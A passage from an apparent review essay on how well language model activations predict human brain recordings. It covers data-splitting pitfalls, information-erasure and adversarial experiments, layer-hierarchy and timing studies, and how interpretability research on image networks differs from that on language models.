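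Nastase accepts the criticism of the random splits but warns against applying it to the whole field. The three datasets are small, and two of them use isolated sentences or short, simple passages, which provide little context for a language model to use. The analysis also covered only brain regions that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Hadidi and colleagues agree that their results apply to these datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had split the data at random. Studies with longer stories often find that better next-word prediction is associated with higher scores.

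A broader negative result is less convincing. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required models to beat several controls, such as random features and activations shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the text. None of 146 combined comparisons passed. But only 35 of 414 prediction tests had given a positive correlation, so the models were predicting badly even before the controls were applied. The result is therefore weak evidence about studies in which models predict well. Comparisons between brain recordings from different sessions passed a similar test in one dataset, but comparisons between people failed it in another.

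### Removing information from the model

Researchers can test what produces a brain score by removing information from the activations and measuring the score again. Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026), in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, did this for conversation, which few studies had examined. Seven Japanese speakers chatted from inside an fMRI scanner with someone outside it. The team ran the transcripts through three post-trained models and fitted separate regressions for speaking and listening.

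They then erased four kinds of information that a linear probe could read. The table gives the resulting fall in the average score at a middle layer of a Japanese version of Llama 3.1:

| Information erased | Speaking | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the utterance | 8% | 8% |
| Which words it contains | 42% | 34% |
| Parts of speech | 29% | 30% |
| Purpose, such as asking or answering | 26% | 31% |

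Word information mattered most, which fits the criticism that scores largely reflect word meaning. However, the four kinds of information overlap, since a short utterance is often just a sign that the listener is following. A single average score also doesn't show how their contributions differ across brain areas. When the researchers separated these contributions, utterance length stood out near movement areas while people spoke and near auditory areas while they listened. The purpose of an utterance tended to matter most in frontal areas.

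Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, removed the match between language models' activations and brain recordings, then tested what else the models lost. They trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to keep predicting text while making their activations useless for predicting fMRI recordings. An added linear layer learned to predict the recordings, and the rest of the network learned to make it fail. As a control, they trained other copies the same way but shuffled the order of the scans, so there was no real match to remove.

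The researchers compared the two kinds of model on more than 200 language datasets. The models without the brain match did significantly worse overall, although they predicted the text used in the experiment about equally well. They also did worse on average in each of five areas, including grammar and meaning, but none of these average differences was statistically significant. Results for GPT-2 were weaker than those for the other models. Models trained to predict the recordings better scored higher than the control, but not always higher than the original model.

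This experiment is an intervention, so it is more informative than another correlation. But the language tests probed the models' activations, so they measured what information was available there, not how well the models wrote or answered questions. The training may also have removed information about word meaning and grammar because it helps to predict brain activity. In that case, the models lost useful information about language that the brain also happens to carry. The result doesn't show that resembling the brain itself makes a model good at language.

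An earlier study by Merlin and Toneva, which López-Cardona and colleagues review, found that some of the match between models and the brain's language areas remained after accounting for individual words and next-word prediction. Models also seem to miss some of what the brain represents. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses that models explained poorly mostly concerned social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on these subjects improved the match.

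### Do deeper layers match higher brain areas?

Many studies find the highest brain scores in a model's middle layers. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports this pattern, and Nakagi and colleagues found it for both speaking and listening. The pattern can reverse depending on how researchers split the data. In the passage recordings, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored higher with random splits, but its middle layers scored higher when researchers held back whole passages.

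Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used some of the same recordings and found that most models matched them best in their final layers, which may be another effect of how the sentences were divided. Parra also found that transformers trained on proteins did not match the recordings. This is evidence against the idea that any transformer would match them, but a protein model has no knowledge of English words, so it is a fairly easy control to beat.

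For the two hierarchies to match, as they do in vision, brain areas closer to the senses must correspond best to earlier layers, and areas further along to later ones. A peak in the middle layers doesn't show this, because every brain area might correspond best to the same middle layer.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for this order in 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They divided the brain into 416 regions and used the 12 layers of a multilingual BERT model to predict activity in each, testing the predictions on whole sections of the recording that they had held out. The model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages. But most pairs of layers did about equally well in most regions, and the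 regions that preferred early layers differed between languages. The activations themselves changed steadily from layer to layer, so identical layers do not explain the similar scores.

GPT-2 gave similar results in English. Mistral, a larger model, showed bigger differences between layers in some regions, but these differences didn't form an orderly progression either. Static word vectors predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT, although BERT's last layer added information beyond its own input vectors in 46 regions.

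The study may have missed a better match for two reasons. The scores were very low, averaging at most 0.038 in any of the large brain networks, so small differences between layers would be hard to detect. The models also received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. Nakagi and colleagues found that scores rose as they gave the model more of the preceding conversation, up to 32 seconds.

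The best evidence that a language model's layers follow the same order as the brain's processing comes from timing. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded brain activity in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a half-hour podcast. For each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, they found the moment, relative to the start of a word, when that layer best predicted the activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, deeper layers peaked later, with a correlation of 0.85 between depth and peak time. Two areas in the temporal lobe gave correlations above 0.9, but an area close to the auditory cortex showed no such order. These figures are for words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly.

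The two studies are compatible. Goldstein and colleagues found an order in time within single areas, which fMRI is too slow to detect, and Yang and colleagues looked for an order across areas. But neighbouring layers of a model are very similar, so 48 layers provide much less evidence than 48 independent observations would. The image network DINOv3 also matched the brain more closely in timing than in location, but it showed some order across areas.

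### Two kinds of interpretability research

Research on image networks and research on language models differ in more than their closeness to the brain:

| | Image networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent standard | The contents of the image, and recordings from the visual cortex | A board, map or set of facts that researchers can work out from the text |
| What successive layers do | Combine edges into curves, textures and parts of objects | Gather information from earlier tokens, combine it and prepare the next token |
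| Reach of an early layer | In a convolutional network, a small patch of the image | Any earlier token in the text the model can see |
| Interventions | Images designed to drive particular neurons in a network or a brain | Edits to the model's activations in the middle of a computation |
| What the brain offers | Well-studied areas, with recordings from single sites in monkeys | Human recordings only, mostly slow or from a few areas |

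In a convolutional network, as in the visual cortex, later stages respond to larger parts of the scene. Language models lack this spatial hierarchy, partly because a transformer's first layer can already bring information from the start of a passage to its end. They do process text in a sequence of steps, and J-lens readings change from noise to concepts to the next token, but this sequence is not spatial. Vision transformers also have wide-reaching attention, so the difference depends partly on the network's design and not only on whether it processes images or text.

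The evidence also differs. Comparisons between vision models and the brain are mostly correlational, apart from experiments such as the one that designed images to control activity in V4. Within image networks, researchers can trace causes through the weights, as Olah's team did to show how windows and wheels combine into a car. For language models, the strongest evidence has come from editing activations. Comparisons between language models and the brain remain mostly correlational, and Merlin and Toneva's experiment changed only the model.

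### No brain area for a board or an Assistant

The visual cortex is a useful reference because neuroscientists had mapped it before anyone compared it with a trained network, and because they could show an animal and a network the same picture.

No such map exists for an Othello board. Researchers could scan people as they play, but nobody knows of cells that represent "C4 is mine", so the researchers would have to train a probe on the brain recordings. They would label the data with the true board, as they already do for the model. The brain recordings would therefore be another thing to explain rather than a standard for judging the model. People also usually see the board, while Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves. Place cells are a closer precedent for a model's map or its count of characters in a line, but the analogy doesn't specify what a language model's code should look like.

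The Assistant is a harder case because, unlike a board, it has no true state outside the model. A brain scan of a person answering questions as a helpful AI system would reflect both the person's own character and the effort of playing a part, and no known brain map separates the two. Nakagi and colleagues compared post-trained models with people in conversation, but their recordings show how people process utterances, not how a model represents the Assistant. Researchers have to define the Assistant by its behaviour and by how it differs from the other characters the same model can play. They can then check whether changing the proposed representation changes that behaviour in the expected way.

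### What full access makes possible

Language models lack such a map, but they are much easier to experiment on than the brain. Goldstein and colleagues had 46 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, six in the temporal pole and none in another area of interest, because doctors had placed them for treatment. Each patient heard the story only once. With an open model, researchers can record every activation, rerun the same passage without noise, and change one vector while keeping everything else the same.

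Researchers can usually intervene more precisely in a language model than in a brain. In the taxi experiments, Beckmann and colleagues could change the model's record of where the taxi was without changing the prompt. A similar test in a rat would mean making a whole population of place cells represent another chosen location without disturbing the animal's senses, memory or goal. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence cells, but they can rarely make such a precise replacement. They also can't raise the same animal again with one part of its experience removed, which Li and colleagues in effect did with a model when they trained a new Othello model on games that never began with C5.

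Researchers can have full access to a model's internals and still not know what to look for. Li and colleagues could read every weight and activation in Othello-GPT but missed its linear representation of the board.
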